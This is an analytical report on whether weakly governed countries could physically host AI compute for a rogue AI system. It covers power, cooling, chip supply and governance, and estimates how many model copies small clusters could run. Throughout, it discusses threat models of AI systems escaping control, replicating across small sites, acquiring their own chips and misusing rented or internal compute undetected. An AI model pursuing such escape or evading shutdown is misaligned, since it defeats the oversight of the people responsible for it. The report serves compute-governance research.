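# Whether Weakly Governed States Could Physically Host Strategically Significant Compute

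## What a computing site needs, and what weak government means

AI systems run on specialized computer chips, and the largest collections of those chips are in a few countries, above all the United States and China. Some accounts of AI catastrophe suppose that this concentration need not matter, because an AI system that has escaped human control, or a group of people working with one, could operate from a country whose government cannot or will not shut the system down. The worry resembles older ones about training camps and drug laboratories in places where the police do not go. But an AI system also needs a room or building full of expensive machines. These machines stop when the power fails, and the larger installations draw as much electricity as a town.

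The question is largely whether a country such as Somalia, Libya or the Democratic Republic of the Congo could physically house enough AI chips to matter to world security. That can mean enough to run a dangerous number of AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own), or enough to train a new model close to the best in the world, which takes far more. A rogue cluster is a group of chips that serves an AI system and is not under the control of any accountable person or institution. In Somalia, the government and the militant group al-Shabaab each control part of the country. Libya has oil, gas and a history of rival administrations. Congo has one of the world's great hydropower rivers and a long-running conflict in its east.

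### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which performs nearly 10^15 operations (FLOPs) a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents so they can express the computing power of a site with mixed hardware as a single number. Eight H100s typically share a server, a box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers are stacked in cabinets called racks. An AI cluster is a set of these chips in one place, networked so they can work on one job.

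A computing site's chips do either training or inference. In training, they process a large body of text or other data to produce a model. After each small batch, they exchange results and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Because they exchange results at every step, the chips normally sit close together. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) notes that plain copper cable between racks works up to about 3 meters, and that optical cable extends the first layer of the network to roughly 50 meters. It cites a reference design for 8,192 chips that needs 292 network switches.

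Inference means running a trained model, as happens when someone types a question into a chatbot. One server, or a handful, can hold a working copy, and the copies do not need to exchange data, so ten thousand chips used only for inference could be spread across ten towns.

### From chips to megawatts

Published figures for the power that 100,000 H100s draw range from 70 megawatts (MW) to 200 MW, mostly because they differ in what they include.

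The 70 MW figure counts only the chips, at about 700 watts each. But chips have to run in servers, and *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry, lists Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW). That comes to 1.275 kW per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also start from Nvidia's server specification and get about 130 MW. Teague and colleagues add the switches that connect the servers and get about 150 MW. Their high figure of 200 MW allows for chips that are denser and use more power than the H100.

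For smaller clusters, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assume a round 1 kW per chip in *How to Catch a GPU*, so 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW. The server rating would give 12.75 MW, but that is a maximum. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, estimates that these sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average. Ten megawatts is therefore a fair estimate of what 10,000 chips use on a busy day, though slightly low for the load the wiring must be able to carry.

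All of these numbers are for IT power, the electricity that feeds the computers. Total power also includes cooling and losses, which Epoch AI estimates add 20–50% across the 96 sites in its database. Most of those sites are large and American. A small site in a hot country with improvised cooling could have a higher overhead.

The power needed for a given amount of computing also depends on the chips. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 946 MW of IT power and about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kW for each. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power, 1,037 MW, but only about 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.27 kW for each, because Amazon fills its sites with chips it designed itself. A buyer with access to the newest chips could therefore get the same computing power from perhaps two thirds of the electricity that H100s need. A buyer limited to older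 or second-hand chips would need more.

Four sizes of cluster cover the range that matters. The total-power column simply adds 20–50% to the IT power.

| Size | H100-equivalents | IT power | Total power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-size | about 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.12–0.15 MW | A dozen or so eight-chip servers |
| Mid-size | 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 12–23 MW | Somewhat larger than the cluster behind GPT-4 |
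| Large | 100,000 | 130–200 MW | 155–300 MW | About what xAI used to train Grok 4 |
| Frontier | roughly 1 million | about 1 GW | 1.2–1.5 GW | The largest known sites in late 2026 |

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the likely cluster for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at about 3 × 10^14 operations a second each. Dividing the cluster's total speed by that of one H100 gives the equivalent of roughly 7,600 H100s. The same guide puts Grok 4 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

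Large data centers are rare. *Compute at Scale* estimated in 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, but only 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 MW and another 110 to 225 above that. A room-size cluster is at the very bottom of the size range that the industry calls a data center. There are hundreds of mid-size data centers, most of them in rich countries. At the frontier size, only one known site had more than a gigawatt of IT power in late 2026.

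### What the site has to have

A cluster of any size needs chips, steady power, cooling, a data link, technicians with spare parts, and physical protection.

Any AI chips used in a weakly governed state would have to be imported, because no such state has an industry capable of making them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in their manufacture: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

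Power has to be steady as well as plentiful. A grid that delivers 15 MW for eighteen hours a day cannot support a 15 MW cluster without generators or batteries for the other six. Data centers in rich countries keep diesel generators for emergencies, but where the grid fails every day, generators become part of the main power supply and need regular fuel deliveries.

Practically all of that electricity turns into heat, concentrated in a small space. Epoch AI describes a current Nvidia rack of 72 chips that draws over 100 kW and takes up about half a square meter of floor. A rack in a data center that does no AI work commonly draws around 10 kW. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove heat that concentrated, so liquid has to run through metal plates on the chips and carry the heat to equipment outdoors. One or two such racks would make up a room-size cluster, so even the smallest of the four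 sizes can need more cooling than an office air conditioner provides. Older eight-chip servers are easier to cool because an operator can spread them out.

The length of the data link matters less than people tend to expect. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, according to Epoch AI, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. A user in London would hardly notice whether the answer came from Virginia or Tripoli. The link's capacity and reliability matter more, because if a cluster loses its connection, its operators still have the chips but can't reach their customers or victims.

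The number of people a site needs depends on whether it is used for training or inference. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed capsule with 864 servers off Orkney for two years. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, which Microsoft attributed partly to the dry nitrogen inside and partly to the absence of people jostling the equipment. Servers can evidently run unattended for a long time. But the capsule held no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, regard hands-on maintenance as the most serious obstacle to a large training run under water. The network connectors in a training cluster work loose, collect dust and fail, and somebody has to remove, clean and reconnect them. One bad link can hold up thousands of chips in a training run, whereas a dead server at an inference site takes down only its own copy of the model.

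A computing site also needs physical protection. A hall full of AI chips is valuable enough to attract thieves, and its power line, fuel supply and data cable are easier to cut than the hall is to storm. Guards help against thieves and militias but do little against another government that has decided to destroy the site.

In most countries an operator buys the chips and hires the engineers, while the state or firms it licenses provide much of the rest, including the grid, the port, the road, permission to land a cable, and the police. Where the state is weak, the operator has to provide these itself or buy them from whoever has them locally.

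### Unable and unwilling

The kind of bad government therefore matters. A weakly governed state cannot enforce its rules over much of its territory or economy. A permissive state could enforce rules on compute (computing power) but chooses not to, or hides what it hosts. Words like "haven" cover both, but for a computing site the two are close to opposites. A permissive state can provide a substation, a customs waiver, a guarded perimeter and a flat denial to foreign inspectors. A weakly governed state may leave the site alone, but it also neglects the substation that the site needs for power.

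Much of the technical writing on hidden clusters concerns the permissive kind. Scher and Thiergart assume that anyone trying to evade an AI treaty is a well-resourced government, and suggest that readers picture the United States and China checking on each other. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could train a frontier model under water. These assumptions are sensible for a treaty between great powers, but they don't help much in assessing Somalia, which has neither the shipyards nor the money. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if a dangerous capability comes to require less computing power, more actors can reach it. Those actors could include countries like Somalia.

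Permissive and weak governments also respond differently to pressure. Other governments can pay, sanction or threaten a permissive government into changing its mind, and it can then close the site. A weak government under the same pressure may sign a promise to close the site but be unable to carry it out.

Real cases will often be mixed. A government that controls little beyond its capital could still rent out a guarded compound there, making it permissive in one district and absent in the others. A local commander or a foreign patron could keep order in a single valley. The authority that matters is whoever controls the cluster's site, which may not be the recognized government.

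### What the governance indices measure

Researchers who quantify weak government usually use one of two sets of country scores, but both are less useful for this question than they appear.

*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the World Bank's latest revision of its indicators, which cover more than 200 economies up to 2024. The Bank scores six dimensions: whether citizens have a say and can hold their rulers to account, how secure the government is against violent or unlawful overthrow, how effective the government is, how good its regulation is, how far the law is respected, and how much corruption there is. The scores summarize perceptions from 35 sources, such as household surveys, company surveys and expert assessments, and the new edition places them on a fixed scale from 0 to 100. The Bank deliberately gives countries no overall score,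 because many of the sources feed several dimensions and a combined figure would partly count the same opinions twice.

Some of the dimensions are less relevant to the problem than their names suggest. Regulatory quality, for instance, concerns rules that promote private business. A country could score badly on it and still be able to send soldiers to a warehouse to shut down the computers inside.

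The Fund for Peace's *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (2024) is meant to measure weakness more directly. It scores 179 countries on twelve indicators, for a total between 0 and 120 in which higher is worse. The Fund, a Washington nonprofit, searches 45 to 50 million English-language articles and reports a year, compares the results with official statistics, and has researchers review each country. The 2024 edition covers events of 2023, so it is already out of date for places where front lines move. It ranks Somalia first at 111.3 (an essay in the same volume gives 113.3), Congo fifth at 106.7 and Libya sixteenth at 96.5. Norway, at the other end, scores 12.7.

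The total combines coups and militias with things that have little to do with state control, such as refugees, population pressure, economic decline and human rights abuses. As a result, Kenya is rated more fragile (86.5) than North Korea (84.9), although few governments watch their own territory as closely as North Korea's does. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to where a cluster could escape the state's notice.

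One of the twelve indicators, on the security apparatus, comes close to what matters here. Its guiding questions cover whether guerrilla forces control territory and whether private armies exist to protect assets. The Fund for Peace reasonably treats a private army as a sign of a country's fragility, but the owner of a computing site may depend on one to keep the site running.

Both sets of scores also describe whole countries, while a cluster occupies a few buildings at most. Congo's industrial mines and Libya's oil terminals have kept working, with interruptions, in states that score very badly. The World Bank warns that its scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms in individual countries, and they are coarser still for judging a single fenced compound. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, went further and dropped "fragile context" as a generic label in the 2025 edition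 of its own fragility report.

Neither index includes three facts that would be useful for assessing a given site: who controls the access road and perimeter, who could stop the fuel trucks, and whether anyone in the national government could order the site shut and be obeyed.

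## Four answers and the case for each

Researchers disagree about whether weakly governed countries matter as places to run dangerous AI. Some believe that any amount of compute worth worrying about needs a capable state behind it, which would rule out Somalia and most of Libya. Others believe that even a small cluster, which could be almost anywhere, is dangerous enough. People who study terrorism and organized crime have found that illicit groups often avoid collapsed states and settle where the power stays on and officials take bribes, which would make Kenya a likelier host than Somalia. A fourth view is that the search for a host country is a distraction, because anyone who wants compute can rent it or misuse it in the United States or another hub.

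Most of this work addresses other questions, such as how to regulate AI companies, how to enforce a treaty or where terrorists hide. Applying it to a data center in Libya requires extra inferences, some of which don't hold.

### Strategic compute needs a capable state

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made this case early, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to explain why governments that hope to regulate AI should start with its chips. Developers also need data and algorithms, but those are information, which anyone can easily copy once it is public. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them unusually easy to govern.

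Large clusters are detectable. The paper's example is an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 MW before counting networking, storage and cooling. Machines like this fill buildings the size of several football fields, and the owner needs permits and an allocation of power from the grid. An operator could put a data center underground or inside another industrial building, but as of early 2024 nobody had demonstrated an underground AI supercomputer.

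Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users also can't use the same capacity at the same time. Software can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can also be measured more precisely than a research team's talent, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is.

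The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Besides the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, Sastry and colleagues point to chip design, where Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). New suppliers can't appear quickly. The most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Together, these properties make a strong case that a weakly governed country could not host a frontier cluster. The operator would need at least tens of thousands of chips from a handful of firms whose governments watch the trade. It would also need a building the size of a large factory, in a country that has few. If foreign governments found the site and wanted it closed, the operator would need protection against sanctions, fuel cutoffs and possibly air strikes, which China could provide but al-Shabaab could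 not.

Excludability helps this case less than the other three properties do. Whoever physically holds the chips controls who can use them, and Sastry and colleagues mostly have in mind cloud companies that obey the law. In a valley run by a militia, the militia or its client holds the chips, and a regulator in Washington cannot stop anyone from using them. Excludability is therefore useful mainly before the chips are delivered.

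The locations of existing AI data centers seem to support the same conclusion. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud providers to list every cloud region the companies offered in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centers near one city, whose computers customers can rent. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries had at least one region with Nvidia's main AI chips.

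They sorted the world into three groups:

- The "Compute North" had chips suited to training, namely the H100 or its predecessor, the A100. It consisted of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, Britain and India.
- The "Compute South" had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running models than to training them. Its 13 members included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
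- The "Compute Desert" was everywhere else, and had no public cloud AI compute at all.

South Africa was the only African country outside the Desert, so Somalia, Libya and Congo were all inside it.

The Oxford team later repeated the count with three European providers added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. A 2025 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, puts the number of countries at 32. The United States, China and the European Union had 75 of the 132 regions. South Africa was still the only African country in the count.

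These counts show where cloud companies have chosen to build, not where a cluster could run. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed gave commercial reasons for the pattern. They said that few customers train frontier models, so providers prefer a few very large sites to many small ones, and that the first customers happened to be in the United States. A country can therefore be in the Desert because it lacked customers.

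Finland, for example, was part of the Desert in the 2023 census because its one cloud region had no Nvidia AI chips. Yet the same paper describes LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani with 11,912 AI-capable chips made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. The census missed LUMI because it counted only Nvidia chips in commercial clouds.

Finland is also a rich country with an excellent grid, so it hardly shows that Somalia could do the same, but it does show how large a cluster the method can miss. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the method, which records the types of chip at a location but not how many there are. A cluster serving a rogue AI system would be private, and its owner would not advertise it on a customer website. The Oxford counts are therefore good evidence that the industry has found little reason to build in weakly governed countries,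 but poor evidence that nothing is there.

A data center outside the main hubs may still be under their control. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for computing power. International law allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, so the United States could have legal authority over much of this capacity.

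That legal hold is weaker in the cases where it would matter most. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or 36% by value. Many of these are probably ordinary sites that got little press coverage. But anyone setting up a rogue cluster would avoid American operators, so the legal hold would not help to stop them.

Dependence on American technology is harder to avoid. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a study of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says it is hard to envision any such project outside China doing entirely without American technology in the near term. A warlord is unlikely to achieve what governments with budgets and diplomats can't, but he needs only one delivery of chips. After that, the supplier's opposition matters mainly for repairs and upgrades.

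### A small cluster anywhere is enough

The case above is mostly about training. Its critics accept much of it but reply that people can misuse a model without having trained it.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to. He considers a scheme that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers. The scheme relies on the facts that Sastry and colleagues describe. Barnett worries that it works only until someone trains a model that is dangerous in itself.

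Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. If the model is dangerous, governments have to find and monitor every small cluster that could hold a copy, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

Preventing copies is hard too. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and a developer who tried to delete them all could not reliably prove to a rival government that none was left.

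Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes models that could do serious damage directly and models that could substantially speed up AI research. Someone with the second kind could use a small cluster to look for better algorithms, which would reduce the compute that the next model needs. The estimates Barnett cites for this kind of progress range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Even at the low end, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. If he is right, the gap between a small cluster and a strategically significant one would keep shrinking.

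Weakly governed countries are a minor part of his argument. He is more concerned with states that refuse to join a tracking scheme, though he thinks other governments could manage a few of them with diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. They would become a problem if together they held enough untracked chips. A weak state that could not find the chips on its own territory would pose the same problem.

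Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and they expect compute regulation to work less well against small deployments. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. They also rate finished models low on detectability and quantifiability, and chips high on both. The two sides nearly agree on the physical facts, since the machines would fit in a room whether they needed a few chips or a few dozen.

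*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* is the most detailed public attempt to work out how far a rogue AI could get without a large data center. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published it in November 2024 for METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They imagined AI agents that earn their own money, acquire their own chips and spread over many small sites, and they found no decisive barrier to a large population of them. But they disagreed with one another about whether such agents would ever pass 10,000 H100-equivalents.

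That number matches the mid-size cluster, but the METR scenario does not require one building. The same chips could run separate copies in several hundred rooms across dozens of countries, without any single government hosting anything remarkable. The disagreement is still informative, because people who had studied the scenario and took it seriously could not agree that it would reach even one percent of the size of today's frontier sites.

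The step from running a model to doing serious harm with it needs the most support. A few dozen chips can do only a limited amount of work in a day, and whether that is enough depends on the task. Sastry and colleagues expect AI systems in general to have more impact the more widely people deploy them. They also give examples where scale would hardly matter, because a single copy might design a new pathogen or malicious software that then spreads by itself.

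Barnett makes a related concession about "inference scaling", which means letting a model work longer on a problem to get better results. If a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of such work, only large clusters could provide enough computing power, and governments would already be watching those under his scheme. He also accepts that an AI system could be good at copying itself yet be far from capable of large-scale harm.

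This argument also gives little reason to worry about weak states in particular, because if a few dozen chips are enough, almost any country will do. A basement in Belgium has better electricity than one in Mogadishu and a lower risk of interference from a militia. A weakly governed country would offer an advantage only once somebody had found the machines and wanted to seize them, since Belgian police could do that the same day and a weak state's police might not be able to.

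### The likely hosts are functioning but lax states

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that al-Qaeda would move to Somalia, which had lacked a working central government for a decade. Ken Menkhaus, a political scientist who specializes in Somalia, thought this was largely a mistake. In *Somalia: State Collapse and the Threat of Terrorism* (2004), he argued that a collapsed state is an awkward place for foreign terrorists because they are conspicuous, they depend on armed factions that may rob or betray them, and there is no real government whose objections might deter a foreign raid. A weak state that still functions, such as neighboring Kenya, has banks, flights and telephones, as well as police who can be bribed.

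Stewart Patrick came to a similar view in *Weak Links* (2011), which compares several cross-border threats, including terrorism and organized crime. He found that these threats were much more loosely connected to state failure than governments had assumed. Smugglers and money launderers want transport and financial services, which the most badly failed states can't offer, so they often prefer countries somewhat above the bottom of the rankings.

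Al-Qaeda's time in Afghanistan before 2001 fits this pattern, even though the country was poor and isolated. The Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan and chose to shelter the group, which made it a permissive state for this purpose.

The argument about infrastructure applies more strongly to machines than to people, because servers need constant power, while a fugitive can live for months in a village without electricity. The danger of extortion is also greater. A fugitive who falls out with his hosts can leave, but a hall of servers can't be moved quickly, and everyone nearby knows how valuable it is.

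A data center would also be easier to hide in a country with an ordinary data center industry. One more building with large chillers and a substation is unlikely to attract much interest there, but it would be conspicuous in a country with almost no data centers.

Legitimate companies choose sites roughly as this argument predicts. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the New York Times that the company looks largely at market need, electricity and skilled labor, and that unreliable power makes much of Africa difficult. Microsoft's project in the region, with the Emirati company G42, is in Kenya. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, which all have limited means and working governments.

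Even in such places progress is slow. Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, spent three years planning what the NZ Herald article describes as one of Africa's most advanced data centers. Google is one of its investors, and its executives met Nvidia's chief executive in person to buy the chips. They ordered hundreds, which puts the cluster between the room-size and mid-size ones. If a well-connected, legal buyer got only this far, an illicit buyer would probably struggle to do better on the open market.

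Some parts of the analogy fail. Terrorists used Kenya partly because it had Western targets, including the American embassy in Nairobi that al-Qaeda bombed in 1998. A computer can reach its targets from another continent. For the same reason, a rogue cluster doesn't need the local customers who matter so much to Microsoft, so its operator could choose a host based on power, labor and protection alone. That opens up places the industry would never consider, such as a remote hydroelectric dam.

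Hosting a mid-size cluster also requires bribing more people, for longer, than using a false passport does. A border guard who accepts a false passport has to look away once, but a mid-size cluster needs the electricity company to supply as much power as a small town uses, month after month, and it needs customs officers and landlords who don't ask questions. A room-size cluster requires bribing far fewer people, but it also gains less from being in a lax country.

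The functioning government that Menkhaus saw as protection is also a risk to the operator. Foreign powers hesitate to raid a sovereign country, but they can press its government to close the site, as they can with any permissive state. A lax state would suit a cluster that no major power has noticed yet. To keep the cluster open after the United States or China demanded its closure, the host would have to value it more than its relations with that country. Kenya, whose president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, seems unlikely to do so.

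So the preference for functioning states probably applies to compute too, at least for installations bigger than a room. The evidence that their governments would be lax is weaker. A country may have data centers and corrupt officials, but its government might still refuse to tolerate a cluster serving a rogue AI system. Studies of terrorism can't settle the question, because no government has yet faced that choice in public.

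### Compute is available inside the hubs

A person in Nairobi can train a model without importing any chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, most AI development uses rented chips that developers reach over the internet. The experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that developers outside the United States could usually train models in American data centers with no significant loss of performance.

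The Kenyan startup Qhala, which is building a language model for African languages, rents capacity from data centers outside the continent. Its staff do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Working around those hours is much less trouble than building a data center in Nairobi, and building one in Mogadishu would be harder still.

People with worse intentions can use the same convenience, and possibly so can an AI system acting for itself. Sastry and colleagues stress that a regulator can learn only a limited amount from knowing where the chips are and who owns them, because the owners rent most of them out. They suggest that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs. When compute is rented this way, the weak point is the supervision of customers in Virginia, and governance in Libya is irrelevant.

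An AI system might not need to rent compute if it is already running inside the company that made it. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that internal use could pose more severe risks than public release, because a model inside the company may have easier access to private code and its own weights. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a later study in which METR, with the cooperation of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, examined what newly trained models could get away with inside those companies.

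This position makes the fewest assumptions of the four. It doesn't require smuggled chips, generators or a warlord's cooperation, and it puts the rogue system next to the best hardware in the world. A government with a limited budget for preventing AI catastrophe could reasonably conclude that improving security at a dozen American companies would help more than any amount of attention to Somalia.

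The position's weakness is that somebody else owns the machines. Excludability works in the hubs as Sastry and colleagues intended, since a cloud company can close an account or expel an intruder it notices. The hubs' value as a base therefore depends on how long the misuse goes unnoticed. They are a poor base if it lasts only hours, but over months an AI system or its human partners might get all they need there, including money and copies of the weights.

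A weakly governed host country could give an operator more time after discovery. An AI system that loses its rented capacity in the hubs might turn to chips that no company can disconnect, in a country where court orders have no effect. Closing off the hubs would then make weak states more attractive. But an operator who waits until that point to buy chips and find a generator would have to do so while the authorities are already searching.

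### Where the four positions part

Some of the disagreement is about which compute to call strategically significant. Sastry and colleagues could be right that only a capable state can shelter a site for training frontier models, and Barnett could also be right that a dangerous model, once trained, can run on hardware that fits in a room. The remaining disagreements are about facts, and different answers would make weakly governed countries much more or much less important.

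| Factual question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a finished model do catastrophic harm with a hundred chips or fewer? | Almost any country could host the danger | The host has to support thousands of chips |
| Can developers split a frontier training run among modest sites? | Weak states could contribute to training as well as running models | Frontier training stays in capable states |
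| Do any weakly governed areas have 10 MW or more of steady power, and a way to remove the heat? | Some of them could host a mid-size cluster | Larger clusters need a functioning state |
| Can a buyer get thousands of chips without the consent of the supplier countries? | The concentrated supply chain is only a delay | Untracked clusters stay small |
| Can an operator find people to run and guard the site where the state cannot? | A local commander could replace a government | Functioning states have a large advantage |
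| Would foreign governments find a mid-size site and be willing to act? | The operator needs a host that can resist them | A lax or absent government is protection enough |
| Can an AI system or its partners misuse compute in the hubs for months? | A host country adds little | A host country matters once the hubs have shut them out |

The answers to some questions determine how much others matter. If a hundred chips are enough to cause the harm, the rows on power and staffing hardly matter, because a few diesel generators and two technicians could keep the site running. If the harm takes 10,000 chips or more in one place, a "no" on any one of power, chips or staff rules a country out.

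## How much compute would matter: running copies or training a model

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many chips an operator needs to run a finished model or train a new one. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the estimate is too low for running models, especially the largest models on older chips.

### The smallest site

Memory sets the minimum number of chips, because they have to hold all of a model's weights in their own fast memory to run it at a useful speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of this memory, so the terabyte of weights that Barnett cites for the largest open models would need 13 chips. In practice the operator would install two eight-chip servers, which have 1,280 GB in total. At 10.2 kW each, they would draw just over 20 kW, or 24–31 kW with cooling and losses. A comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) implies that an average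 American home uses about 1.3 kW, so the servers alone would use as much electricity as about 16 homes.

The newest open models are bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) in a file of 1.56 terabytes. Twenty H100s have enough memory for the file, but the model must also split evenly across the chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, found that 32 was the only number of 80 GB chips that worked. That many chips fill four servers, which draw about 41 kW. Hyperstack had the model running eleven minutes after launch, on chips that rented for $64 an hour in total.

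An operator who accepts a slightly older model needs less compute. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts its weights at 500 GB when stored at four bits each. Seven H100s can hold them, so one server is enough. Epoch AI rates the model about level with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025.

The smallest viable cluster is therefore between one and four servers, which even Somalia could host. What it can't do is run many copies.

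### From chips to copies

Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words; a thousand tokens are about 750 English words. Large models also use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, and these are its active parameters. Each active parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token, so writing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. The number of copies that a cluster can run at once is then:

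copies = (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. At 10% utilization, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, does 10^18 useful FLOP per second. Each copy of a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^13 FLOP per second to generate 50 tokens per second. The cluster can therefore run 100,000 copies, or ten per chip, on 10–15 MW of IT power.

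Fifty tokens per second is within the normal commercial range, since leading models generated 30 to 60 tokens per second in Epoch AI's spot checks. A person writes much more slowly, so the number of copies understates how much text the cluster could produce compared with the same number of people.

The result is only as good as the inputs, and some of them could easily be off by a factor of ten.

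| Inputs for 10,000 H100s | Copies at once |
|---|---|
| Base case: 10% utilization, 100 billion active parameters, 50 tokens per second | 100,000 |
| A smaller model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.6 | about 310,000 |
| 30% utilization | 300,000 |
| 1% utilization | 10,000 |
| 10 tokens per second per copy | 500,000 |

### The limit that long contexts set

Utilization is low because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. When a copy receives a document, the chips process all of its tokens in parallel, and their arithmetic speed is the limit. But the copy then writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips read the weights from memory again. Operators reduce this waiting by running many copies together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Epoch AI calculates that, on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, adding more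 copies stops helping at about 870 simultaneous users with short requests.

Each copy also needs its own working memory, called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text it has read and written. The cache grows with the amount of text the copy is working with (its context). Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000.

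In the base case, suppose the operator divides the 10,000 H100s into 625 pairs of servers, each holding a one-terabyte model. Every pair then has 280 GB of memory left over. To reach 100,000 copies, each pair has to run 160, which leaves each copy 1.75 GB, enough for about 50,000 tokens. If each copy needs room for 128,000 tokens, only 62 fit on a pair and the total falls to about 39,000. Spreading each set of weights over 64 chips instead of 16 would free enough memory for more than 100,000 such copies, but the chips would need a good network between them.

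Agents tend to need long contexts because they accumulate instructions, code and records of what they have already tried. According to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, this kind of work now dominates commercial inference. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 if every request had 8,000 tokens of input. The estimate falls to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million at 128,000.

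Those chips made up about 40% of a world total that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at 20 million H100-equivalents. Proportionally, 10,000 H100-equivalents could run roughly 500,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 with short contexts, 150,000 with medium ones, or 12,500 with long ones. The long-context figure is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the chips reprocess the whole context for each request, while a well-run agent service keeps the cache from one step to the next. Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of the context can come from the cache.

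### What the chips achieve in practice

Epoch AI's estimate already includes a correction for real conditions. Its uncorrected calculations overestimated throughput by a factor of five on average when compared with 111 actual runs.

For the largest open models, the shortfall can be much larger. Lambda, another company that rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 on two servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips each. A B200 is worth a little over two H100s. With 32 requests at once, the servers together generated 298 tokens a second, or about nine per request. Even counting the input they processed, this was less than 1% of the chips' peak speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from such pairs would run about 9,000 copies, each at a fifth of the speed in the base case. Lambda was showing customers how to get started, and a specialist could certainly do better, but an operator in a militia-run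 valley may get results closer to Lambda's.

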